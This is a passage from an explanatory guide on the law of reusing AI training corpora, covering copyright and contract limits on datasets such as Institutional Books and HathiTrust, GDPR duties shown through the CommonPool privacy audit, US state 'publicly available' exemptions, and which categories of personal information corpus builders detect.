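Share-alike and no-derivatives terms affect a released model only if its weights contain or adapt the text, which is disputed. The non-commercial term depends less on that question because it already applies when a developer copies the text for training.

One side points to memorisation. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, that this was reproduction under copyright law, and that the mining exception did not cover it. The ruling was open to appeal. By that reasoning, weights can also hold a copy of a share-alike article, and anyone who releases those weights shares the article.

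The other side points out that weights are mostly statistics about language, and that a licence can't extend beyond the rights it is based on. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It later got permission to appeal the "infringing copy" decision.

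The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges saw lyrics that the model had reproduced almost word for word, while the London judge worked from evidence that the model held no copies. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether someone can extract protected expression from the model, and the answer varies between documents within the same model. A blog post that appears once among trillions of tokens probably can't be recovered in recognisable form, but a small dataset used many times in fine-tuning, or a famous text with thousands of copies online, may well be reproduced verbatim.

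The argument that share-alike terms bind the weights is fairly weak for most documents in a large training run. It is stronger for a model fine-tuned mainly on one share-alike source, and anyone who plans to release such a model under a different licence should at least test how much of the source it can reproduce verbatim. Van Oort and colleagues left out all share-alike text. That caution makes more sense for a publicly funded project that aims to avoid any legal doubt than for a typical developer.

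If a developer agrees by contract not to use a dataset in a commercial model, a court can enforce that agreement without deciding whether the model's weights are a copy of the dataset.

### Contracts on text that nobody owns

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, but it can restrict them even where copyright doesn't. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a student had bought the cheap consumer version of a CD of telephone listings and resold the data online. A US appeals court enforced the CD's non-commercial term against him, even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a website's contractual ban on copying song lyrics.

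EU law, oddly, can allow tighter contractual restrictions on an unprotected database than on a protected one. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the legal limits on database contracts protect users only where copyright or the database right covers the database. The owner of any other database can restrict its use as far as ordinary contract law allows. By the same reasoning, Article 3 may let a research team override a contract that restricts use of a copyrighted novel, but not one that restricts use of a novel in the public domain.

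Restrictions also come from sources other than copyright and contract. Harvard Library warns that privacy, publicity rights or a donor's requirements may limit some uses of public domain works.

#### The Institutional Books terms

For the Harvard books, the Institutional Data Initiative's *Terms of Use for Early-Access* set these conditions:

- Use is non-commercial only. Open-source and public-interest projects are welcome even if they indirectly support commercial use, as long as they are unaffiliated with commercial actors or intent.
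- Anyone affiliated with a commercial organisation, or planning a commercial use such as model training, must contact the initiative first.
- Nobody may pass on the data, in whole or in part.
- Users may share only outputs that are significantly transformed and can't replace the original, such as evaluations or summary statistics.
- Public-facing work must credit the initiative and Harvard Library.
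- The terms are provisional and apply only to the early-access release.

These terms are stricter than CC BY-NC, which allows redistribution. They also depend partly on who the user is. A company's employee has to write to the initiative first, even for a non-commercial use that CC BY-NC would allow without asking. Users also promise to cover Harvard's losses if they break the terms, which a small team may want to consider before agreeing.

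The clause's examples of permitted outputs don't include trained weights. The clause arguably still allows a model's release, because a model is certainly a transformed output and nobody would use one as a substitute for a million books. That argument would be harder to make for a model that could recite whole chapters.

At least one corpus redistributes text from Institutional Books. The Corpus of Open Greek takes 89% of its about 594 million words from there and repeats the early-access terms on its own download page. Its compilers may well have had permission to redistribute the text. Passing on the terms is good practice either way, because the next user would otherwise not know that the contract exists.

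The terms drew objections at once. In *License discussion*, a thread on the dataset's forum, PatentPilotAI (2025) predicted that large companies would take the text anyway and everybody else would avoid it. The initiative replied in June 2025 that the final dataset would have a permissive licence. Greg Leppert, its executive director, told a Wikimedia research mailing list that the terms were a time-limited experiment meant to favour open and non-commercial users while winning support from commercial ones.

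Some forum users suspected another reason. One quoted a contract between Google and the British Library that requires the library to try to stop third parties from downloading its scans for commercial purposes or redistributing them. Another replied that Harvard had set its own limits and could relax them. Neither had Harvard's contract with Google, so the thread doesn't show who was right.

It is unclear whether the permissive licence is in place yet. In August 2026 the initiative released the reprocessed text and 22.6 million images from the same books (Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*). A new release doesn't change the contract on an old one, and each may have its own terms. A developer should read and save the page for the exact dataset, and assume that the early-access terms apply to the 2025 text unless that page says otherwise.

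#### HathiTrust's limits on Google's scans

HathiTrust also offers public domain books in bulk, with restrictions that depend partly on who scanned them. Its *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* counts 6,649,535 such volumes available to researchers in the United States as of February 2019. Google scanned about 88% of them. Researchers can get those only if their institution has signed a distribution agreement with Google, and HathiTrust lists 40 institutions that have. They may use the text only for scholarly research and may not use it commercially, host it elsewhere, build search services on it or share it with third parties.

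Researchers don't need an agreement with Google for the other 814,045 volumes, but HathiTrust supplies them in bulk only on request and only for non-commercial research. A company therefore can't train a commercial model on either set under these arrangements, even though every book is in the public domain or under a Creative Commons licence.

Recipients must also delete a book if HathiTrust later finds that it is still in copyright. A team that has already trained a model on the book can delete the text file but can't easily remove the book's influence on the weights, so it should keep a list of the volumes used in each training run.

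The restrictions apply to particular copies of the books. HathiTrust explains that, for individual books, Google's scans and the machine-read text may carry limits on reuse, but text transcribed from the images does not. Books scanned by others don't have Google's limits either. A publisher could scan the same edition from a local library without any obligation to Google or HathiTrust, though this is practical for 50 books and not for five million.

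These limits don't automatically apply to Institutional Books. Newsday reports that Google worked with Harvard to retrieve the volumes from Google Books, so Harvard got its copies by a different route and under different terms.

#### talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM

A language model's licence may reveal little about the contract on its training data. For example, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Much of that text came from Institutional Books, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*. On Hugging Face, the chat version of talkie is labelled Apache-2.0, which permits commercial use. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, reports the same licence for the base version.

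Releasing talkie under a permissive licence did not necessarily breach the dataset's non-commercial terms. talkie's Hugging Face page lists the organisation as a non-profit, and in its early-access terms, the initiative welcomes open-source projects that indirectly support commercial use. Anthropic helped with funding and compute, which might count as a commercial affiliation, but the initiative asks teams with such an affiliation to get in touch, and this team evidently did. Levine and colleagues thank three of the initiative's staff for helpful discussions, including Leppert, who later praised the team's care with data in Harvard Magazine. The initiative may have given explicit permission or read its own terms as allowing the release.

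A company that downloads talkie has agreed to the Apache licence and has probably never seen the early-access terms. Its risk from those terms is low, because it has no contract with the initiative. Sharing the corpus itself could breach the terms, which ban redistribution. Levine has said that the team will try to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. Scripts would avoid the ban, because each user would obtain the books and accept the terms personally.

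TypewriterLM depends on the collection even more heavily. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of text published up to 1913, 97.7% of which came from Institutional Books. They announce the release of the models and datasets but don't name a licence for either in the paper, so anyone who wants to use them should check the licence label on each item's page.

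The TypewriterLM datasets need a closer look than the weights. Luo and colleagues built 287,860 question-and-answer pairs whose answers are made from the wording of historical texts, to keep modern language out of the chat versions. If the answers include passages from Institutional Books, the early-access ban on sharing the data "in part" could apply unless the initiative agreed to the sharing. Lowry-Duda and colleagues, who work for the initiative, name both TypewriterLM and talkie as early users of the collection and raise no objection to either. A developer who needs certainty can ask the initiative what it allowed.

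### What a developer can do about a restriction

The simplest option is to exclude the restricted text. A large developer usually loses little by doing this because it has thousands of other sources, and the main expense is software that can trace every document's terms. A small team with a specialised subject may lose nearly all its training text. Without Institutional Books, TypewriterLM would have had about 1.2 billion tokens instead of 54 billion, far too few for a model of its size.

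Permission to train on a small amount of text is often cheaper than people expect. Source Library's *AI & Data-Mining Licensing* offers training rights to its translations and transcriptions of old books for at least $250 a book, or $200,000 a year for the full corpus. A small team could license 20 books for as little as $5,000, while a company that wanted more than 800 would do better to license the full corpus. Large developers can afford such fees, but their lawyers have to negotiate with hundreds of owners. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* notes that access to books for AI has depended largely on which companies can afford it, and that academics and small public-interest groups have mostly been left out.

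Collective licences reduce the need to negotiate with each publisher. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses works for many publishers, has added AI rights to its annual licence for US colleges, according to PPC Land's *CCC adds AI reuse rights to its annual copyright license*. Those rights are for internal use, so they may not be enough for a college that wants to release a model publicly. For Institutional Books, a developer can ask for permission by email, and the terms include an invitation to do so.

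A separate non-commercial model suits researchers who never planned to sell anything. A training run of talkie's size takes about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. On rented Nvidia H100 processors at $2.50 an hour, running at 40% of their peak speed, it would cost roughly $35,000, excluding staff and failed attempts. The bigger drawback for a small team is that it can't turn the model into a product later without retraining it.

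A large company would rarely repeat its biggest training run just to include restricted text, but it can afford to train a smaller research model on that text. It then has to keep the research model separate from its products, which means not starting a commercial model from the research weights and, to be safe, not training one on the research model's outputs. The company should also repeat the restriction prominently in anything it releases, because such labels are usually lost within two steps of reuse.

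A developer that relies on an exception can keep the most text but faces the most uncertainty. A university in the EU that trains for scientific research has the safest version of this option, because rightsholders cannot override Article 3 with opt-outs or with contract terms on protected works. A start-up that uses Article 4 has to check for opt-outs and keep the evidence. In the United States, a small company pays almost nothing to rely on fair use until somebody sues, and then it may be unable to afford the defence even if it would win. A large company can pay its lawyers but is a far more attractive target for a lawsuit. Damages also multiply with the number of works, up to $150,000 each for wilful infringement, so a large developer has good reason to document where each copy came from before it decides that the training was fair.

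A copyright exception does not help with a contract such as the Institutional Books terms. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and these books are not under copyright. A developer who has accepted the terms and wants to do something they forbid should ask for permission or get the text elsewhere.

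## What personal-data law asks of someone who reuses a corpus

The limits on the Harvard books come from institutions that control copies of them. Personal-data law gives many of the people described in a corpus rights against whoever holds it, even though they usually have no control over it themselves. Compilers often try to protect these people by blurring faces or masking email addresses. An audit of DataComp CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images, shows roughly how much personal information remains afterwards.

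### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool is a table of 12.8 billion image links, each with the caption from the original web page. A research team built it from Common Crawl's 2014 to 2022 snapshots and released it in April 2023. Users run a script to fetch the images from the original sites.

The curators warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, and said they meant it for academic research. They filtered out sexual images and used a program called SCRFD to mark faces, which the download script blurs unless the user turns blurring off. Hugging Face, which hosts the table, also works with a tool that lets people search for their own data and ask for its removal. But the curators didn't search the captions for items such as email addresses or identity numbers.

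Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1% of the dataset), downloaded in April 2025 with the default settings. They used OCR to read text in the images, then searched that text and the captions using keywords and a personal-information detector. The detector flagged names in 1.3 million captions, but it was often wrong, so they counted only what they had confirmed by hand.

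A keyword search for résumés and cover letters returned 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Hong and colleagues found that 805 of these were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for a LinkedIn profile or news story with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title or graduation year, and found one for 168 of them.

| What the auditors counted | Found | Estimate for all of CommonPool (95% interval) |
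|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters of people they could find online | 168 in 12.8 million entries | 136,000 to 200,000 images |
| Images with a human face where SCRFD had marked none | 854 in 100,000 entries | 100 to 119 million images |
| Images from sites in US children's privacy programmes | 315 in 12.8 million entries | 272,000 to 358,000 images |

Most of the résumés included contact details, and some included a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The auditors also found passports, driving licences, and credit cards with the holder's name and security code. In a separate check of images with location tags, 28.6% had precise coordinates. That suggests about 29,000 such images in the sample and perhaps 29 million in the whole dataset.

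The intervals in the table account for sampling error but not for errors in the search. The résumé figure is probably too low, because the keywords were in English and many real people have no public profile. It also counts images rather than people. Twenty of the 168 appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the data doesn't support Hong and colleagues' later reference to 136,000 individuals' résumés.

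The other two estimates are less serious than they sound. Most of the unblurred faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), which is too small to identify most people. Only 14 of the 315 images from the children's programmes showed a child's face. The audit establishes that the dataset contains passports and credit cards, but not how many.

These rates do not apply to a text corpus such as FineWeb, but the audit shows that blurring a face does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption.

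### Why downloading a corpus creates duties

CommonPool's table has a CC BY licence, but like any collection licence it covers only the curators' own rights, which don't extend to other people's personal data, such as passports. Compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't depend on a licence either. The GDPR puts the main duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it counts collecting and storing as processing. A company that downloads a corpus to train its own model is therefore a controller from the moment it saves the file.

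The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addresses reuse in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). When a developer trains on a dataset that somebody else scraped, the developer and the scraper are in principle each responsible for their own processing, so the developer can't rely on the scraper's compliance. If they chose the collection criteria together, they may be jointly responsible. This division hardly matters for CommonPool, because each user's own computer does the scraping.

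These draft guidelines are for private organisations. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026 and the final text may differ, but the draft is the most detailed account so far of what EU regulators expect.

The GDPR applies to any organisation established in the EU that processes personal data there. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Hong and colleagues argue that scraping could count as monitoring, as European regulators found with Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs for a face-search service. That argument is weak for a team in Texas that trains a translation model and never offers it in Europe. Once the team sells the model in Europe, it should assume that the GDPR covers the training too.

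Holding the data also creates security duties. If someone steals a copy of a corpus that contains usable card numbers, US state laws may require the company to notify the cardholders, most of whom it cannot contact. That alone is a good reason to filter a corpus before putting it on a shared server.

### Finding a lawful basis

Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent would be the most natural one, but a developer can't ask millions of strangers. The EDPB adds that people who post on a public page have not thereby consented to scraping, and that a missing robots.txt file is not consent either. Private developers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which has three conditions:

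1. **The interest is legitimate.** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. A developer of a general-purpose model should at least state whether the aim is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or outside use.
2. **The processing is necessary.** No less intrusive method would work as well. Narrower collection or synthetic data may be such a method.
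3. **The person's interests don't outweigh the developer's.** This depends on how private the data is, what could happen to the person, and what they could reasonably expect when the data went online.

The earlier canal forum post shows how the conditions apply to different parts of one page. A model can learn about stove repair from the post, probably with little harm to the author. But the model gains nothing from the retired woman's mobile number, and a simple pattern search could remove it, so keeping the number fails the necessity condition. Hong and colleagues make the same point about the résumés, which a general image model hardly needs.

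Safeguards can tip the balance in the third condition. The EDPB suggests leaving out certain sources, making it easy for people to object, replacing identifiers and reducing the risk that the model repeats memorised data. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), developers who take such steps are much more likely to pass.

Hong and colleagues doubt that a CommonPool user could rely on legitimate interests, since nobody whose photograph went online in 2015 expected this use. In May 2025, however, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted that basis for Meta's training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and refused a consumer group's request to stop it. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, and Meta had told its users about the plan and let them object. Someone who downloads a scraped corpus has no user accounts through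 which to contact the people in it, so the ruling is weaker support for that person's reuse.

A developer who filters the corpus, records the reasoning and publishes a way for people to object has a reasonable case under personal-data law, but the fact that others trained on an unfiltered download is a poor justification for doing the same.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator set out expectations for developers of generative models on 8 October 2026. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that they broadly match the EDPB's, with differences over documentation and sensitive data. A team that works in both the UK and the EU needs to check both sets of expectations.

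### Notice, objection and erasure

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person, within a month at most. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says that private developers should not rely on this exception routinely and should weigh the effort against the effect on people for the dataset as a whole. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards are all relevant.

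Two of its examples show when a developer has to write to people individually. In one, a developer collects twenty years of social media and forum pages, without direct identifiers, from possibly millions of people. Writing to each of them would be disproportionate. In the other, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion among 5,000 members of a closed group. The data includes their full names and email addresses, and the developer has to write to them.

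Even when the exception applies, the controller has to publish the information. For a reused corpus, the notice should cover:

- the kinds of personal data, the purpose and the legal basis;
- the sources, as completely as possible, with reasons for any omissions;
- how to contact whoever supplied the dataset, ideally with a link and an explanation of how they collected it;
- people's rights and how to use them.

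The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the scraped web addresses and the dates of collection. The list is easy to produce if the corpus includes each page's address, but close to impossible if the addresses were discarded.

Anyone can object to processing of their data that rests on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If it has none, the person can also have the data erased. The controller usually has one month to reply.

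A developer may be unable to tell which records concern the person making a request. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify people, and in such cases it suspends the rights of access and erasure unless the person supplies enough detail to find the data. It does not suspend the right to object. The woman on the canal could send her phone number, which a developer can find in seconds in an indexed corpus. Someone who remembers only that a blog once carried their photograph gives the developer far less to search for.

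### The stricter rule for sensitive categories

The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals matters such as health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them. Data about criminal convictions has its own restrictions.

The exceptions are a poor fit for scraped text. Getting explicit consent is impractical. The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards, and a company building a product will rarely qualify. Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which could include someone's own blog about living with diabetes but not a neighbour's post about that person's illness. Hong and colleagues found 22 captions that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, eight of them from news sites, and the people named may not have published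 that information themselves.

Under the GDPR, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify a person. The audit's legal analysis is too broad because it treats every recognisable face as biometric data. It also lists children's information as a special category, but the GDPR's rules on children are in other provisions.

Read literally, the prohibition on processing sensitive data might rule out web-scale training, because any corpus of a billion pages contains at least one sensitive item. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

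In *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines, the court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer has taken measures to avoid collecting it and to stop the model from spreading it. The Cologne court reasoned similarly about third parties mentioned in Meta users' posts.

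This compromise is sensible but fragile. The Court of Justice has not applied the search engine case to training data, and the EDPB wants developers to examine each use separately. The argument also covers only data left in a corpus incidentally, so a team that downloads patients' forum posts to train a medical chatbot can't use it to justify processing the health data in them.

### What happens to a model trained on unlawful data

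The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, that a finished model may contain personal data, although developers sometimes argue that it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, and that ordinary queries could reveal it, even by accident. Regulators are to judge this case by case from the developer's documentation.

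Whether a model still holds personal data matters to anyone who builds on another team's model. If a developer trained unlawfully but the resulting model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of later use. If the model still holds personal data, a company that deploys it should have checked how the developer got the data and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. This check should be more thorough for riskier deployments. If the same developer trains and deploys the model, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use.

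Insignificant risk is a demanding standard for a large language model, which can reproduce rare strings from its training data. A small classifier that sorts documents into ten topics should meet it easily. Even if a model meets the standard, the opinion does not exempt the corpus, which remains full of personal data.

Replacing names with codes may help a re-user more than it helps the compiler. In *EDPS v. SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that such data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because some recipients have no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This rarely helps re-users of web text, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the original page with the author's name on it.

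### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position includes a new article on AI. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would allow personal data to be used in developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen notes that many companies already rely on this basis, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute.

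White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected a bigger change, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, and kept the existing definition. White also reports new provisions to allow some sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. *Caught in the web* (2026), published by a law firm, says the package would create an explicit legal basis for leftover sensitive data, which would give the EDPB's compromise firmer legal support.

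None of this is law, and member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's position "digital expropriation" and writes as if member states had already passed it. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. For now, a re-user has to meet the current rules, and a plan that works only under the new article should wait.

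### "Publicly available" information in US state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and most exempt "publicly available" information, which the GDPR does not. The definitions differ in ways that matter for scraped text. Each of the laws below exempts data from these sources:

| State | Government records | Widely distributed media | Made public by the person | Made public by someone the person told |
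|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the person restricted the audience |
| Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the person restricted the audience |
| Oregon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Colorado | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

Suppose the canal were in California and the woman had given the forum member her number without asking him to keep it to himself. His post would probably make the number publicly available under California's law, and she would then have no right under that law to have a company delete it. She would have a better claim in Oregon or Colorado, because she never published the number herself.

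Many re-users fall outside these laws. California's law covers for-profit businesses with annual revenue above roughly $25 million, and smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and has covered many nonprofits since July 2025, but it normally applies only to organisations that process the data of at least 100,000 residents. Hong and colleagues think a corpus of billions of items would easily reach that number.

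#### The argument that the exemptions are too broad

Hong and colleagues argue that people share things with a particular audience in mind. Strangers can see a résumé on a job site or a question in a support group, but such posts are hard to find and easy to forget. A scraper removes that protection by gathering them in one place. Many people also posted before generative AI existed, so they could not have considered this use.

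They argue that the existing wording already excludes most scraped data. In both California and Oregon, a company that claims a person made something public needs a reasonable basis for believing it, and a crawler copies billions of pages without making that judgement. They want state attorneys general to enforce this reading and legislatures to make it explicit. Their draft law would exclude scraped data from the exemption unless the company could show that the person published it without restriction and knowingly allowed any later use, and that the site's terms permitted scraping. Sensitive data and children's data would never be exempt.

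Hong and colleagues' reading of current law is persuasive for identity documents but weaker for news. California and Oregon exempt widely distributed media whether or not the person wanted the coverage, and roughly a quarter of the audit's captions linking names to religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation came from news sites. Oregon's exemption probably covers sensitive data too, because the state treats it as a kind of personal data. This weakens Hong and colleagues' claim that Oregon requires consent for children's data whatever its source. Their own draft would close this gap, which suggests that it exists in current law.

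#### The case for keeping them

American law strongly protects the use of lawfully obtained facts. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. A state ban on training on public web pages would invite the same challenge. The exemptions also stop politicians and executives from using deletion rights to remove accurate reports about themselves from commercial databases.

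A rule against automated collection would also apply well beyond AI. Search engines and web archives copy pages in the same indiscriminate way, as do many companies that track fraud or disinformation. None of them could prove that whoever wrote a 2012 forum post knowingly allowed every later use. In practice, the draft's conditions would ban collection for everyone except those who already hold the data.

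That last effect may be the best argument against the draft. If sites can set terms on who may scrape them, large platforms can train on their own users' posts and shut everyone else out. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court warned that letting such companies control access to public profiles could create information monopolies.

Legislatures could avoid most of these problems with a narrower reform that removes identity numbers, financial details and children's data from the exemption but leaves news and government records in it. Few people publish a passport scan on purpose, and search engines and language models have little need for one.

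### When copies have already spread

People often discover a corpus years after its release, when thousands of others have a copy. By then, a single deletion achieves little. If someone takes a photograph that is listed in CommonPool off their website, new users can't download it from there, but the caption and link stay in the table and earlier users keep the image. Hong and colleagues found that 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked. One site that now requires a login accounts for about 0.4% of the dataset, or roughly 50 million entries.

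Copies of the image may also remain on other sites. The auditors traced a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had collected it from a separate image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the dataset.

Each holder of personal data tends to refer a person's request to another holder. When someone found their medical photographs in LAION-5B, a similar dataset of links, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the photographs was responsible. Under the GDPR, that answer is incomplete, because a link with a name in the caption can itself be personal data, and whoever distributes it has to deal with a valid request.

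A controller that has disclosed personal data must tell each recipient if it later erases the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants copies and links removed. A publisher doesn't know whom to notify when anyone can download a file anonymously. If it asks users to register, it can at least send them a list of deletions, so registration is useful even when the licence is fully open.

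In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice went further for online marketplaces. An advertisement on a Romanian marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace should have identified advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and taken measures against copying. Courts may not treat a corpus publisher the same way, but the ruling gives anyone who republishes scraped text a reason not to rely entirely on later complaints.

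A re-user who receives a valid request can delete the material from the stored corpus and leave it out of the next training run. They should also keep a coded record of what they deleted, such as a hash of a phone number, because the next Common Crawl snapshot may contain the same page. They should also check for new versions of the corpus. For example, LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

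The EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes that admission but complains that the draft's demands don't always reflect it. A developer can block the name or number in the model's answers, which reduces the harm but leaves the information in the weights. Retraining a large model for one request would usually be disproportionate, so it makes far more sense to remove obvious identifiers before training.

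### When data about the dead falls outside the law

The GDPR does not apply to the dead, which makes old archival corpora much easier to reuse than web text. Member states may add their own rules, and Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. In the United States, federal rules protect a patient's medical records at hospitals and insurers for 50 years after death, and California restricts commercial use of a celebrity's name and likeness for 70.

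Corpus builders seldom know which people in a text have died, so they need a cautious assumption about lifespan. The UK's National Archives suggests 100 years. It advises archivists to assume, when a record doesn't give someone's age, that an adult was 16 at the time and a child was a newborn. In 2026, a corpus builder who follows this rule would presume that adults in documents from before 1942 and children in documents from before 1926 are dead.

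Under this rule, everyone in the Polish corpus that ends in 1918 counts as dead. The Boston newspapers run to 1930, so a few people whose births they announced may still be alive. The Korean newspapers released in full run to 1962, and someone aged 20 in that year's court reports would be 84 now. The articles may well be out of copyright in South Korea while the people in them still have privacy rights.

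Information about a dead person can also concern a living one. In a 2007 opinion, EU regulators gave the example of haemophilia, where a record that a dead woman carried the condition can reveal something about her son's health. Adoption files and old criminal cases can also concern living relatives. A team that works with court or hospital archives should check what the records imply about children and grandchildren before relying on dates alone to rule out personal data.

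The safest assumption is that everyone mentioned in web text is alive. The woman with the stove parts may have died since Common Crawl copied the page, but the corpus would not show it, and her number may now belong to somebody else.

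## Which categories of personal information need detection

No detector can search for everything that counts as personal data, so a team needs a list of specific things to look for, such as this one:

| Category | Example | Why search for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names linked to other facts | A named driver and the reason he was sacked | Anyone can look the person up | Hard: names are easy to find, the link is not |
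| Contact details | A private mobile number, a home address | Harassment, fraud | Email easy, phone moderate, address hard |
| Government identity numbers | A social security or passport number | Identity theft | Moderate: formats vary by country |
| Financial accounts | A card number with its expiry date | Theft | Fairly easy: many numbers have check digits |
| Passwords and access keys | A key to a cloud account, left in a program | Immediate entry to the account | Keys often easy, passwords hard |
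| Network and device identifiers | A home IP address | Ties activity to a household | Easy, though version numbers can look the same |
| Precise location | Coordinates stored in a photograph | Shows where someone lives | Coordinates easy, descriptions hard |
| Faces and voices | A family snapshot, a recorded call | Face or voice matching can lead to a name | Moderate: detectors miss small faces |
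| Dates and places of birth | "Born in Leeds, 4 May 1961" | Used in identity checks | Moderate: most dates are not birth dates |
| Health, religion, sexuality, ethnicity, political views | A post about a named colleague's depression | Discrimination; stricter law | Very hard: no fixed format |
| Criminal records | An old conviction in a local paper | Lost jobs; stricter law | Hard: keywords find the topic, not the person |
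| Information about children | Names and ages in a school's race results | Risk to safety; a child can't judge it | Hard: pages seldom state ages |

The list includes names only where they are linked to other facts, because names are so common that masking every one would ruin most news reports and biographies. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of two large English corpora, in which names made up 97.3% of the PII that a detector found in C4 and 96.1% in the Pile.

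### What corpus builders search for

Most teams have searched for much less than this. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 59 languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the project first built tools to detect names, ages, street addresses and government identifiers, among other things. It lacked the time to run them on so much text and could not fully assess their effect, so it used simple patterns for four types of personal information instead. According to *BLOOM* (2022), it applied these patterns only to the web-crawled part, which it considered the riskiest. That part is 38% of the corpus.

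*Dolma* (2024), which documents a three-trillion-token corpus, lists three types of personal information, and Penedo and colleagues masked only two in FineWeb. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a longer list for The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub.

Three newer lists differ just as much. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on academic PDFs, which its developers screened for personal information. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company SK Telecom. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) documents a corpus of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

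| Corpus | Types searched for | Part searched |
|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (2022) | Email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses, long numbers such as phone and card numbers | Web-crawled part |
| The Stack (2023) | Names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, keys, passwords | Code and discussions about it |
| Dolma (2024) | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Web, Reddit and GitHub parts |
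| FineWeb (2024) | Email addresses, public IP addresses | All |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Government IDs, login details, and medical, location, job, education or biographical facts linked to a person | Academic PDFs |
| A.X K2 (2026) | Mainly email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers | The company's own corpora |
| Moltbook Files (2026) | Email addresses, phone numbers, bank and card numbers, cryptocurrency details, US social security and tax numbers, passwords, keys | All posts and comments |

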